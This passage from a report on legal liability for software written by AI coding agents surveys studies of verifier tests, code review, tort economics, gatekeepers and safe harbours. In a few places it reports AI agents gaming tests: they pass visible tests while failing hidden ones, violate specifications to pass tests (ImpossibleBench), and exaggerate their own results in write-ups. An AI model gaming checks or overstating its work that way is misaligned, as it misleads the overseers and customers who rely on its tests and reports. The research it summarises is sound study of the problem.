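| Same model, from the specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, with the program in view | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
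| Same model, both stages | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Another provider's model (GPT-5.5), both stages | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Each percentage is the share of seeded faults that a set of tests caught. To compare the builder with the two-stage verifier, Sion and April checked which had caught each fault more often over the five runs. The verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder on one, and they tied on the other 34. If the two were equally good, each untied fault would be equally likely to favor either one, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1, in either direction, would be 2 × (1 + 12) / 2¹², or about 0.006. Sion and April had registered this comparison in advance, so they could not have picked it for its result.

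A court would care less about the overall ten-point improvement than about the faults that got past the builder's tests. Over 46 faults and five runs, the builder's tests missed a fault 34 times out of 230 and the verifier's missed one 10 times. The verifier must therefore have caught at least 24 of the builder's 34 misses, or 71%, which is comfortably above the 50% that a civil claimant has to exceed. The rate varies a lot between services. The verifier caught all 13 of the builder's misses on room booking but none of the five on equipment loans, where both sets of tests missed the same fault in every run.

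The builder's and verifier's tests differed on faults seeded in subtle interactions that the builder had programmed correctly but never tested. For example, the payment service had to tie each idempotency key to the user to recognise a repeated payment even after the user logged in again. One seeded fault tied the key to the login session instead, which could let a second payment through. The builder's tests never caught this fault or a similar one in another feature, while the verifier's tests caught them in six of ten attempts.

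GPT-5.5, the verifier from another provider, did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none. The comparison covered only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been weaker at this job. Still, the result would make it hard for a claimant to argue that a company was careless merely because its builder and verifier came from the same supplier.

### False alarms and faults nobody planted

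A company that released only programs that passed all of the two-stage verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs. Most of these blocks came from a mistake by the researchers. Their test harness, the program that runs the tests, did not supply the inputs that some tests needed, so those tests failed on any program. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests the researchers had counted as invalid. In one run, the builder identified the problem, explained it and left its code unchanged.

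When Sion and April ran those tests properly, the blocks fell from 14 to 8. They fell to 2 when the researchers also ignored every test that failed on the reference program. A company building something new has no reference program, so it would face something closer to 8 blocks in 15, and an engineer would have to investigate each one.

A more serious limit is that every program the builder wrote was correct, so the experiment measured how well tests catch planted faults and could not measure how often they catch an agent's own mistakes. In the duplicate-payment case, the agent built its misunderstanding of the specification into its tests. A builder that has understood the specification can leave gaps in its tests, but it won't make that mistake.

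The experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues is closer to that case because it used faults that models had made. Fresh tests caught 25% of the faults and the first tests caught 14%, so fresh tests would catch between 13% and 29% of the faults that the first tests missed. The shops' lawyer would cite the other experiment, which puts that share at 71% or more, and the company's lawyer would cite this one.

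Some of the difference probably comes from the code that the test writer sees. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 291 requirements from real software projects, each with a program that met it, and asked for checks to accept correct programs and reject faulty ones. The agents missed the fault in 18% to 35% of tasks and rejected a correct program in 15% to 27%. The best agent made neither error in 63% of tasks.

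The researchers then repeated 100 of the tasks with a faulty program in place of the correct one. They had told the agents to treat the specification as the standard, but the share of tasks in which an agent got both right fell by 19 to 31 points. Claude Opus 5 caught 33% of the faults, down from 66%. GPT-5.6 still caught most of them, but its checks rejected the correct program in 29% of tasks, up from 4%. In Sion and April's study, the verifier could safely read the builder's program because the program was right. A company can't know beforehand whether its program is right, which is a good reason to have the verifier write its first tests before it sees any code.

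### Agents that pass the tests they can see

Sion and April's builder also passed all the hidden tests, but its services were small and their specifications precise. In the larger projects that Zhao and colleagues set, Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The largest gap was 21 points in projects of under 10,000 lines and 100 points in projects of over 25,000 lines, where an agent passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so a small project can still have serious defects. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably help.

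Developers see the same thing outside benchmarks. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a feature that did not work at all even though it passed all 38 of its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately.

A hidden test can also be wrong about what the software should do. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents repair reported problems in open-source software. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that a stricter set of tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests. For 55 repairs they considered wrong, they used an AI model to judge whether the original problem report required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. By that judgment, the report clearly required it for only 6 repairs and did not for 32. Many of these repairs may therefore have done what the user asked.

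A court would face the same difficulty if an expert wrote a test after the loss and the program failed it. The failure shows a defect only if the program was supposed to pass. The payment company's specification settles this because it prohibits a second charge. If the specification were vaguer, the experts would argue about what the company had promised to build. The 2025 benchmark *ImpossibleBench* avoids the problem by giving agents tests that contradict the specification, so any program that passes must violate it. Sion and April cite the benchmark as evidence that agents often violate specifications to pass tests.

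### What AI reviewers catch

Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review the same repairs, 55 wrong and 35 correct, at three levels of effort. A review cost 12 cents or less on average. The reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong repairs and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. The strongest model caught 11 more wrong repairs at medium effort than at low, but only one more at high. If one repair in six is wrong, as in the study's source data, using that model at medium effort would raise the share of accepted repairs that are correct from 83% to 91%. The researchers concluded that no setting is "a strong gate", which is more believable because two of them work for a company that uses this kind of review in its product.

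Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, got better results by checking whether an AI reviewer's five most important comments mentioned a known bug. They used 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, and 64.2% of those that people had discovered only after accepting the change, at about $3 a review. But the study did not count false alarms, and a comment that mentions a bug is less useful when the other four are wrong. An engineer who looks only at whether the reviewer approved the change would also miss that comment.

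The reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that nobody could see from the changed lines alone. On one company's private code, results were up to 25.5% lower, partly because finding more of its bugs took knowledge of the wider project.

In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer caught all five textbook programming errors, such as a mistake about leap years. When errors broke an unstated convention of a trade, such as how insurers divide a premium over part of a year, it caught between 0% and 100% of them, depending on the model and the trade. Each experiment used only five functions, so the exact rates mean little. Both running cases also involve trade knowledge, namely that a bank that doesn't respond may still have taken the money and that people type .5 for half a unit. A reviewer is more likely to use such knowledge if someone has written it into the specification.

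### What human reviewers catch

Many companies would answer that a person also checks the work, but there is much less evidence about how well that person does it. In Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues' *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers completed 72 reviews of programs with planted problems. The researchers asked each developer for three reviews: one without help, one that started from a review by GPT-4, and one that started from a complete list of the planted problems, presented as AI output. With the GPT-4 review, developers kept 89% of its findings and concentrated on the places it had flagged. They found more minor problems than they did without help, but did not find more of the serious ones, and they took just as long. Even the complete list saved no time, because the developers still had to check each item.

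GPT-4 is a very old model, and a better AI reviewer would flag more of the right places. But people may well still look where the AI points. That tendency would explain why the engineer in the duplicate-payment case did not think about banks after seeing two comments about variable names.

Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code has mixed effects. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they read code written by people, some of it falsely labelled as AI output. The practitioners looked at the labelled parts for longer, up to 60% longer where the code was complex, but their eye movements showed no more thorough reading. The study did not measure whether they found more faults. In an earlier laboratory study of 28 students, *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), those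 who knew that AI had written the code checked and repaired it better.

In the largest of these experiments, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers whether to accept changes to code, some correct and some not. According to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), labelling a change as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong changes when the code was more complex. AI reviewers also missed more bugs in large changes, so adding a human reviewer and an AI reviewer may not help much with a release that is too big for either.

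AI suggestions can also add to a reviewer's work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024 in which reviewers took longer when they could see AI-written corrections, because they felt they had to check those too. Meta removed the delay by showing the corrections only to the person who had written the code.

None of these experiments reproduces the working conditions of an engineer who has forty agent-written changes to approve by Friday. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily) among the subjects that still need controlled and field studies. Until researchers do those studies, Htin's "liability sponge" argument rests mostly on what happens to people who supervise other kinds of machines.

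### How often developers say they check

Surveys of normal practice are some evidence of what reasonable care requires. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries how they treat changes written by people and by AI. About 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes. If they still had doubts after a review, 43.9% would block an AI's change, compared with 19.4% for a person's. More than half said working through the critical cases themselves was enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, and they put less weight on test coverage than they would for a colleague's work.

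These answers would reflect badly on a company that approved its agent's work because the tests passed, but they are self-reports. Khojah and colleagues concluded from their own interviews and eye-tracking that what reviewers intend to do differs from what they do.

Roy quotes Fawzy and colleagues (2025) as finding that 36% of practitioners who generate code with AI skip quality checks entirely, and that another 10% leave the checking to the AI that wrote the code. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from 101 practitioner sources, not a representative sample of developers. They also concern "vibe coding", in which people accept generated code with little inspection, so high rates of skipped checks are unsurprising.

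Roy also quotes Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that 69% of the professional developers they studied carefully review every change an agent makes. Both figures could be accurate, since they describe different people. It would be an overstatement for a claimant to use the 36% to show that the payment company's whole industry is careless, or for a company to use it to show that skipping checks is normal.

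Records of what people did are better evidence than either. Rahman and colleagues cite repository studies, including one by Duma and colleagues (2026), which found that many changes submitted by agents received no human review.

### An agent's account of its own work

A busy reviewer or auditor may read only the agent's summary. AI reviewers can make a similar mistake. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers relied on misleading change descriptions or code comments and missed the bug.

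This was a research task rather than software testing, and two models on one task can't establish how often agents exaggerate. But Epoch AI could measure the gains itself, so it did not have to rely on the write-ups. Someone who reads "retries tested, no duplicate charges" likewise needs to check the claim by opening the test or running the program.

### What a court could expect

A court could reasonably expect a company that sells payment or medical software to have tests written from the specification by an agent that has not seen the code, because the tests would save more than they cost even on pessimistic figures. Suppose one release in a hundred contains a defect that the builder's tests miss and that would cost customers $300,000. If fresh tests caught 13% of these defects, the lowest rate consistent with Konstantinou and colleagues' figures, they would save an average of $390 a release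 (0.01 × 0.13 × $300,000). If 8 releases in 15 raise a false alarm that takes an engineer two hours to investigate at $100 an hour, the investigations would cost about $107 a release, plus a few dollars for the AI.

Keeping changes small enough to review also takes little effort, and the experiments on both human and AI reviewers support it. A company would struggle to justify skipping an AI review that costs $3 or less for this kind of software. But it shouldn't get much credit for a clean review, because the reviewers in Shen and colleagues' study accepted so many wrong repairs.

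The average share of faults that an agent's tests catch matters much less for a known hazard, such as a number written without its leading zero. Whether the tests catch 25% or 95% of faults in general makes little difference if the company never tested an input like ".5".

The evidence can't yet support a numerical standard, such as a minimum number of tests or a required detection rate, because the results vary too much with the size of the program, the kind of fault and the code that the tester has seen. A court also can't use it to decide how many hours of human review are enough, or whether the verifier should come from another supplier. An expert who quotes a single percentage for "AI testing" should have to explain which of these experiments tested software like the defendant's.

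Any figure would also go out of date quickly. The best reviewer Yang and colleagues tested found 71.9% of the bugs, while a model the same company had released five months earlier found 47.7%. A court has to judge a company by the tools available to it when it released the software, so an expert who reruns the check years later with a newer model may make an ordinary oversight look careless.

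## Which rule gives the strongest reason to check

Testing payment software against its specification, with tests written from that specification, would save more than it cost. But the company selling the software would pay for the tests, and most of the savings would go to shops and shoppers. Whether the company orders them depends partly on how much of the loss from a defect the law would make it bear. A judge wrote down the basic calculation for this kind of decision in the 1940s, and economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, mostly for cars and factories.

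### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was moored off a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. It broke loose after a tug's crew had readjusted the mooring lines and gone back aboard the tug. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank. Its owner was supposed to provide an attendant, apparently only from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., but the attendant had been ashore for 21 hours.

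Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, asked whether the owner had been careless too. (He had also decided *The T.J. Hooper*.) He compared the burden of keeping someone on board (B) with the probability that the barge would break loose (P) multiplied by the loss if it did (L). Leaving the barge unattended was careless if

B < P × L

Hand decided that, in a crowded wartime harbour, someone should have been on board during working hours, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

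The same calculation works for a release of the payment service. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the release contains a defect that would cost shops and shoppers $5 million, which is an expected loss of $100,000. An independent check costs $30,000 and catches 60% of such defects. It therefore saves $60,000 on average and is worth buying. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

No check removes the whole risk, so economists correct Hand's formula by comparing the cost of a precaution with the amount by which it reduces the expected loss. If the check cost $80,000, the company would be careless under the original formula for skipping it, because the expected loss is $100,000. But the company would be spending $80,000 to reduce that loss by only $60,000.

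### What the company does under five rules

If the company knows these figures and wants to spend as little as possible, and if courts compensate the shops and shoppers in full despite the economic-loss rule, the company's choice depends on the liability rule.

| Rule | Expected cost to the company without the check | Expected cost with the check | Does the company check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, where a passing test suite counts as care | $0 | $30,000 | No |
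| Negligence, where the court weighs cost against benefit | $100,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability | $100,000 | $70,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, but the company has only $1 million to pay | $20,000 | $38,000 | No |
| Liability on the tool maker alone | $0 | $30,000 | No |

If a passing test suite counts as care, the agent's sixty passing tests already protect the company, and spending another $30,000 on a check adds no protection. If the court weighs cost against benefit, skipping the check is careless and exposes the company to the full $5 million, while buying it removes the liability. Under strict liability, the company pays for any defect that gets through even if it bought the check, but the check cuts the chance of one from 2% to 0.8%.

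Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the general version. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x)h

A strictly liable company pays for both its care and any harm, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes the expected total cost. Under negligence, a company that meets the court's standard pays only for its care, while one that falls short also pays for the harm. If the court sets the standard at the level that minimizes the expected total cost, the company meets it, and the two rules produce the same amount of care.

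That result depends on the court setting the right standard. Under strict liability the court has to measure only the harm, while under negligence it also has to work out what a check would have cost and what it would have caught. Experiments on AI-written tests differ widely on how much a check would catch. A negligence standard also can't cover care that nobody can observe, such as how often a driver looks in the mirror, which is Shavell's example, or how attentively an engineer reads a test. A strictly liable company benefits from attentive reading even if no court could tell whether it happened.

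Negligence has another weakness when a check catches fewer than half of all defects. If the check in the example caught 40%, it would save $40,000, or $30,000 after its cost. But if that average were the only evidence, every shop's claim would fail on causation. The company would never have to pay, so it wouldn't check. Under proportional liability, which Shavell describes, a defendant pays a share of the loss equal to the probability that it caused the loss. The company would then expect to pay $40,000 if it skipped the check, so it would buy the check. Expert evidence about which defects the check would have caught could have the same effect.

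The table leaves out the company's own losses. If a defect would cost the company more than $2.5 million in lost customers, it would check even if it owed no damages. But the risk of losing customers gives it this reason to check only if the shops can tell a careful company from a careless one. Shavell shows that if the shops know only how often payment services fail on average, a company can't charge more for taking more care.

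### Whether to release at all

The liability rule also affects how many releases a company makes. Suppose a new feature would earn the payment company $50,000, and the figures for the check and the defect are the same as before. Checking costs $30,000, and the defects that still get through cost $40,000 on average, for a total of $70,000. Under negligence the company pays only the $30,000, so it releases the feature and makes $20,000, while its customers bear the $40,000. Under strict liability the company would pay both costs and lose $20,000, so it doesn't release the feature.

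This point matters more with coding agents because they make each release cheaper to produce. A negligence rule that works well when a company ships one release a month may leave customers with much larger losses when it ships ten a day, even if it checks every one carefully.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If the feature also saved the shops $40,000 that the company couldn't charge for, it would be worth $90,000 in total, more than the $70,000 it costs, but strict liability would still stop the release. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, counts benefits to outsiders among the few features of AI that justify adjusting tort law. He thinks AI otherwise fits existing product rules fairly well.

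### Companies that can't pay

The fourth row of the table is the most awkward for supporters of strict liability. A company with $1 million loses $1 million whether it owes $1 million or $5 million. The check reduces the chance of that loss by 1.2 percentage points, which is worth $12,000 to the company, so it won't spend $30,000 on the check.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) finds that limited assets weaken a defendant's incentive to take care sooner under strict liability than under negligence, because proper care removes all liability under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability. In the example, a strictly liable company checks if it has more than $2.5 million to lose. Under a negligence rule that weighs cost against benefit, it checks if it has more than $1.5 million. A company with $2 million would therefore buy the check only under negligence.

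Shavell assumed that care takes effort, not money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, argues that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money, because a company that might go bankrupt is partly spending money its creditors would have taken anyway. In the payment example, this lowers the strict-liability threshold only slightly, from $2.5 million to $2.48 million.

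A liability cap in a contract has the same effect as a shortage of assets. If the payment company's terms limited its total liability to $1 million, then however rich the payment company was, it would make the same choice as a company that owned only $1 million.

Insurance could restore the reason to check, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. Full cover for the unchecked release would cost about $100,000, and four-fifths of that would go toward losses the company couldn't pay itself. The law could make insurance compulsory, as it does for drivers. If the insurer could verify the check, it would charge $100,000 without it and $40,000 with it, so the company would spend $30,000 on the check to save $60,000 on the premium. If the insurer couldn't tell whether anyone had checked, the premium would be the same either way. The company would have even less reason to check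 than it had without insurance, because it would no longer risk its own $1 million.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that compulsory insurance may also exclude small companies that ought to be in business. His other remedies include safety regulation, criminal penalties and holding a richer party liable as well.

Insurers have sometimes changed how professionals work. In the mid-1980s, anaesthesia accidents were costing the insurer of Harvard's teaching hospitals a disproportionate amount. Anaesthetists there studied the claims and in 1985 adopted rules requiring continuous monitoring of a patient's breathing and circulation. The American Society of Anesthesiologists issued similar standards the following year. Accidents and premiums later fell, though better equipment was spreading at the same time.

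A software insurer could similarly require a separate verifier and ask for its logs, but checking that an engineer had thought about them would be much harder. Htin adds that insurers see claims from many companies, so they may notice patterns of failure that a single company would miss or hide.

### When the tool maker can take care too

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that losses should fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply, a party now known as the cheapest cost avoider. Htin thinks that for AI this is usually the developer, because making one model easier to oversee costs less than the extra oversight all its users would otherwise need.

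The tool maker seems better placed to take some precautions, and the payment company others. For example, the tool maker can easily make its agent write tests in a fresh session, but the payment company can more easily find out what a bank does when a connection times out. Shavell notes that the idea of a single cheapest avoider depends on one party's precaution being enough by itself.

Suppose the tool maker could spend $2,000 per release on checks in fresh sessions, which would catch 20% of the defects, and the company's own $30,000 check would catch 60% of the rest.

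| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The tool maker | $2,000 | $80,000 | $82,000 |
| The company | $30,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| Both | $32,000 | $32,000 | $64,000 |

If only one of them can act, the company is the better choice, but the total cost is lowest when both act. If the tool maker alone is liable, it pays for fresh sessions, the company does nothing, and the total cost is $82,000. The tool maker could try to fix this by contract. An independent check would save it $48,000, and if it charged that much less for releases that had one, the company would buy the check. But the tool maker would need a way to confirm each check, and a flat monthly subscription gives no such discount.

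Splitting strict liability equally also fails. Once the tool maker has done its part, the company's check prevents $48,000 of expected loss, but the company would save only half of that, $24,000, which is less than the check's $30,000 cost. A split of 70% to the company and 30% to the tool maker would make both precautions worthwhile, but a court would need to know all these figures to choose it. Shavell shows that if the parties could adjust their care by small amounts instead of making one yes-or-no choice, no fixed split would be ideal, because each party would always bear less than the full loss.

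Negligence works better here because a party that is careless while the other is careful pays for the whole loss. Skipping the check would cost the company $80,000 in expected damages, and skipping fresh sessions would cost the tool maker $40,000, so both take care. This is probably the best economic argument for keeping negligence claims between companies even where an injured person can rely on strict liability.

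The shops can also take precautions, such as comparing each day's payments with their orders. Under pure strict liability they would have less reason to do so, because the company would compensate them anyway. Reducing the damages of a shop that ignored obvious duplicates would restore some of that reason.

### Auditors as gatekeepers

An auditor who didn't write the defective software might still stop a company from selling it by refusing to give it a clean report. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) uses "gatekeeper liability" for liability placed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it.

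Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, says this strategy's success depends on the gatekeeper's assets and expertise, and on how easily a client can find someone more lenient. If the payment company can replace a demanding auditor with one who signs a template, making the demanding auditor liable achieves little. The lenient auditor must also be liable and have the money to pay.

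Much of this theory concerns clients who commit fraud. The payment company did not want a defect, so it might well thank an auditor who found one. The conflict begins when fixing the defect would delay a release or lose a sale.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists several recognised weaknesses of holding gatekeepers liable. Gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than preventing wrongdoing, they depend on their clients for income, and several working on one deal may leave gaps between them. Tuch also considers a proposal to give gatekeepers immunity if they report suspicions to a regulator. Broad immunity would give them little reason to keep investigating after they report, while narrow immunity would make reporting mainly an extra burden.

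Partnoy's *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* proposes instead that the banks, accountants and law firms that help companies issue securities each be strictly liable for an agreed and published share, perhaps 10%, of whatever the issuer had to pay investors. Having investigated properly would be no defence, so they would gain nothing from paperwork produced only to support one. But a 10% share may be too small to make real checking worthwhile. An auditor with that share of the original $100,000 risk would spend $30,000 on the check to save only $6,000, and would need a 50% share to break even.

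Changing who pays the auditor may give a stronger reason to check. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

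The experiment changed several things at once and did not change anyone's liability. Its results are still encouraging for software audits, because a customer or insurer could choose the auditor and repeat a sample of the tests. Rerunning a software test is also much easier than remeasuring a chimney's emissions.

### Vague reports, missing records and ritual signatures

A liable auditor can reduce its risk by testing more or by promising less. Partnoy observes that law firms spend "untold hours" on investigations for securities issues and then give extremely narrow legal opinions. A software auditor could likewise replace "we tested retries and found no duplicate charges" with "management has described its retry procedures", which is safer for the auditor but almost useless to a shop.

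Cunningham argues that emphasizing liability makes gatekeepers less willing to take on work such as detecting fraud, and proposes rewarding them for doing that work. Software companies similarly pay outsiders for each security flaw they find. A company could pay its verifier a bonus for each confirmed defect, though it would have to refuse payment for trivial ones.

Liability can also discourage companies from writing down what they find. Suppose the payment company is strictly liable, but a shop that sues can prove its case 95% of the time with the company's test records and only 60% of the time without them. Including damages, the company's average cost is $60,000 if it skips the check, $68,000 if it checks and keeps full records, and $54,000 if it checks and keeps no records. Its cheapest choice is therefore to test the software and keep nothing in writing. If testing always creates records,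 it is cheaper for the company not to test.

Kraakman's 1998 chapter traces this problem to work by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, who showed that a company may monitor its employees less if the results can be used against it. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines several remedies, mainly for deliberate wrongdoing. One is to keep a company's internal audits out of court, as at least 18 American states had done in some form for environmental audits by the end of 1996. Doing the same for software audits would encourage frank reports but take away evidence that an injured person may need.

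Another remedy is to adjust the penalty so that keeping good records doesn't increase the damages a company expects to pay. In the example, the company would pay $8.3 million if it had kept no records and $5.3 million if it had kept them. Its expected damages would then be the same either way, and the check would again be worth buying. Ordinary damages don't work this way because they only compensate for the loss. Courts can achieve part of the effect by assuming that any missing records the company should have kept would have counted against it.

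Ritual sign-off is likely when a court sets the standard of care too low. If a $500 signature counts as reasonable care, the company will buy the signature instead of the $30,000 check, just as it relies on the sixty ticks in the first row of the table. Strict liability removes this temptation because a signature doesn't reduce the damages. If the standard is unclear rather than low, Shavell's model tends to predict too much care, because companies pay for extra checks to protect themselves from a court's mistake.

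### Evidence from medicine, auditing and aviation

No good study yet shows how liability affects the testing of AI-written software, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

In medicine, liability seems to increase checking. *Defensive Medicine* (2019), by the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, studied US military hospitals, where active-duty service members could not sue over careless treatment but their families could. The researchers estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Some of the extra care due to liability therefore seems to have protected doctors more than patients.

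Evidence from auditing is mixed. Congress made it harder to sue auditors over securities fraud in 1995. Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan found in *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (2001) that auditors afterwards became less likely to warn of a company's possible failure before it went bankrupt. But Clive Lennox and Bing Li (2012) found no evidence that British firms' audits got worse after the firms became limited liability partnerships, which protected the partners' personal assets. The firms themselves could still be sued and had reputations to lose, which may explain the difference.

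A 1994 law ended most claims against the manufacturers of small planes once the planes were more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that planes became less likely to have an accident after passing that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. Companies that use coding agents might similarly check less if toolmakers were liable, although pilots, unlike software managers, also have their own safety at stake.

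None of these fields matches software closely. American doctors can usually pass the cost of an extra test to insurers, while a software company pays for its own tests, so liability might increase checking by less. But the extra checks might be more useful, because agents' own tests still miss many faults that a second set would catch. The medical evidence is mainly a warning against judging checks by the number of tests. A company worried about lawsuits could ask its agent for six thousand tests instead of sixty, at almost no cost, and all of them could use the same simulated bank.

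Lawsuits are also an expensive way to encourage care. Shavell cites estimates that for every dollar a victim receives through the liability system, a dollar or more goes to lawyers, courts and the parties' time. That cost may be worthwhile if the threat of a lawsuit leads companies to buy useful checks. If it doesn't, insurance could compensate the shops at much lower cost.

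## Whether passing a recognised check should limit liability

A legislature can also reward checking directly, by limiting the liability of companies that meet a stated standard or pass a recognised check. Lawyers call such a rule a safe harbour. If a safe harbour covered the dosing app and a testing body had passed the app before release, the company might owe the injured user less or nothing, depending on the form of the protection.

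| Form | What happens when the user sues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The claim fails once the company shows that the app had passed | California's SB 813 in March 2025 |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes the company took care, or isn't liable, unless the user proves otherwise | Ohio's HB 628 |
| Cap on damages | The user can win, but only up to a limit | The US SAFETY Act of 2002 |
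| Evidence | The court weighs the check along with everything else | SB 813 as enacted in September 2026 |

Congress passed the SAFETY Act after 11 September 2001 to protect sellers of anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security reviews a product and decides how much insurance its seller must carry. If the product fails in a terrorist attack, the seller's liability is limited to that amount, but the victims at least know that the insurance exists.

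Treating a passed check as evidence changes the law much less, because American courts already let a company show that it followed a standard or passed an inspection. A jury can usually still find the company liable.

### The case for a safe harbour

A company deciding how to test a release can't know what a court will consider careful several years later. Results from experiments on AI-written tests differ so widely that two honest experts could give a jury opposite answers. With a safe harbour, the company knows before the release what it has to do, and its insurer knows what to ask for.

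Fear of lawsuits can discourage companies from keeping test records, but a safe harbour can also encourage them to do so if they need the records to qualify for protection.

Small firms have the most to gain from such a limit, because even a successful defence can cost a small developer more than it earns in a year. Some American states already offer similar protection for data security. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses that follow a recognised security framework a defence to certain claims over data breaches. A 2025 Texas law shields businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages after a breach if they had a suitable security programme. The requirements are lighter for the smallest businesses, and customers can still recover their losses.

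The strongest argument is that protection might prevent injuries by persuading more companies to check. Suppose 1,000 companies each release an app with a 2% chance of a defect that will injure one user, and a check catches 60% of such defects. If 30% of the companies buy the check, their apps injure about 16 people. If the promise of immunity raises that share to 90%, the apps injure about nine. The safe harbour has spared about seven people, and it has left about seven others, whose apps had passed, without a claim. (The figures are invented.)

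### Neither safety nor compensation

The central objection to safe harbours is that the check does not prevent harm to people like those last seven, yet passing it shields the company from their claims.

Some of the people denied compensation by a safe harbour would have recovered nothing under negligence law either, because the company had been careful. The safe harbour hurts those who could have proved carelessness, perhaps because the company ignored complaints after its app had passed the check. It also hurts anyone who could otherwise have relied on strict liability.

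Immunity can also change which check a company buys. In the earlier payment example, a release carried an expected loss of $100,000, and a $30,000 check caught 60% of the defects. Suppose another recognised verifier charges $5,000 and catches 10%. Under strict liability, the company's average total cost is $70,000 with the thorough check and $95,000 with the lenient one, so it buys the thorough check. If both give immunity, the company pays only the fee, so it buys the lenient one.

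American law on medical devices suggests a way to limit this problem. In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter through its most demanding process, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that federal law barred his negligence and strict-liability claims. In 1996 the Court had allowed similar claims over a pacemaker. The agency had cleared that device through a lighter process, mainly because it resembled devices already on sale. The demanding review took 1,200 hours on average, compared with 20 for the lighter one. A dosing app would probably go through the lighter process, so its user could still sue.

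### Safe harbours for secure software

In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed making software companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions. It would also have stopped companies with market power from disclaiming that liability in their contracts. Companies that developed and maintained their software securely would have had a safe harbour, based on practices such as those in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Secure Software Development Framework. Congress has not enacted the proposal.

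The strategy would have paired the safe harbour with new liability, whereas a bill that only reduces existing liability gives injured people nothing in exchange.

A standard based on good practice also has a gap, because the payment company could write down its security requirements, review its code, test every release and still charge shoppers twice. In *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), Jim Dempsey, who teaches cybersecurity law at Berkeley, proposed a list of known dangerous features that would make a company liable however good its process was. The safe harbour would cover only flaws that are harder to find. Under that approach, a dose field that misreads ".5" should get no protection, since the Omnipod 5 recall had already made that kind of fault public.

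### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version of a bill under which the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional.

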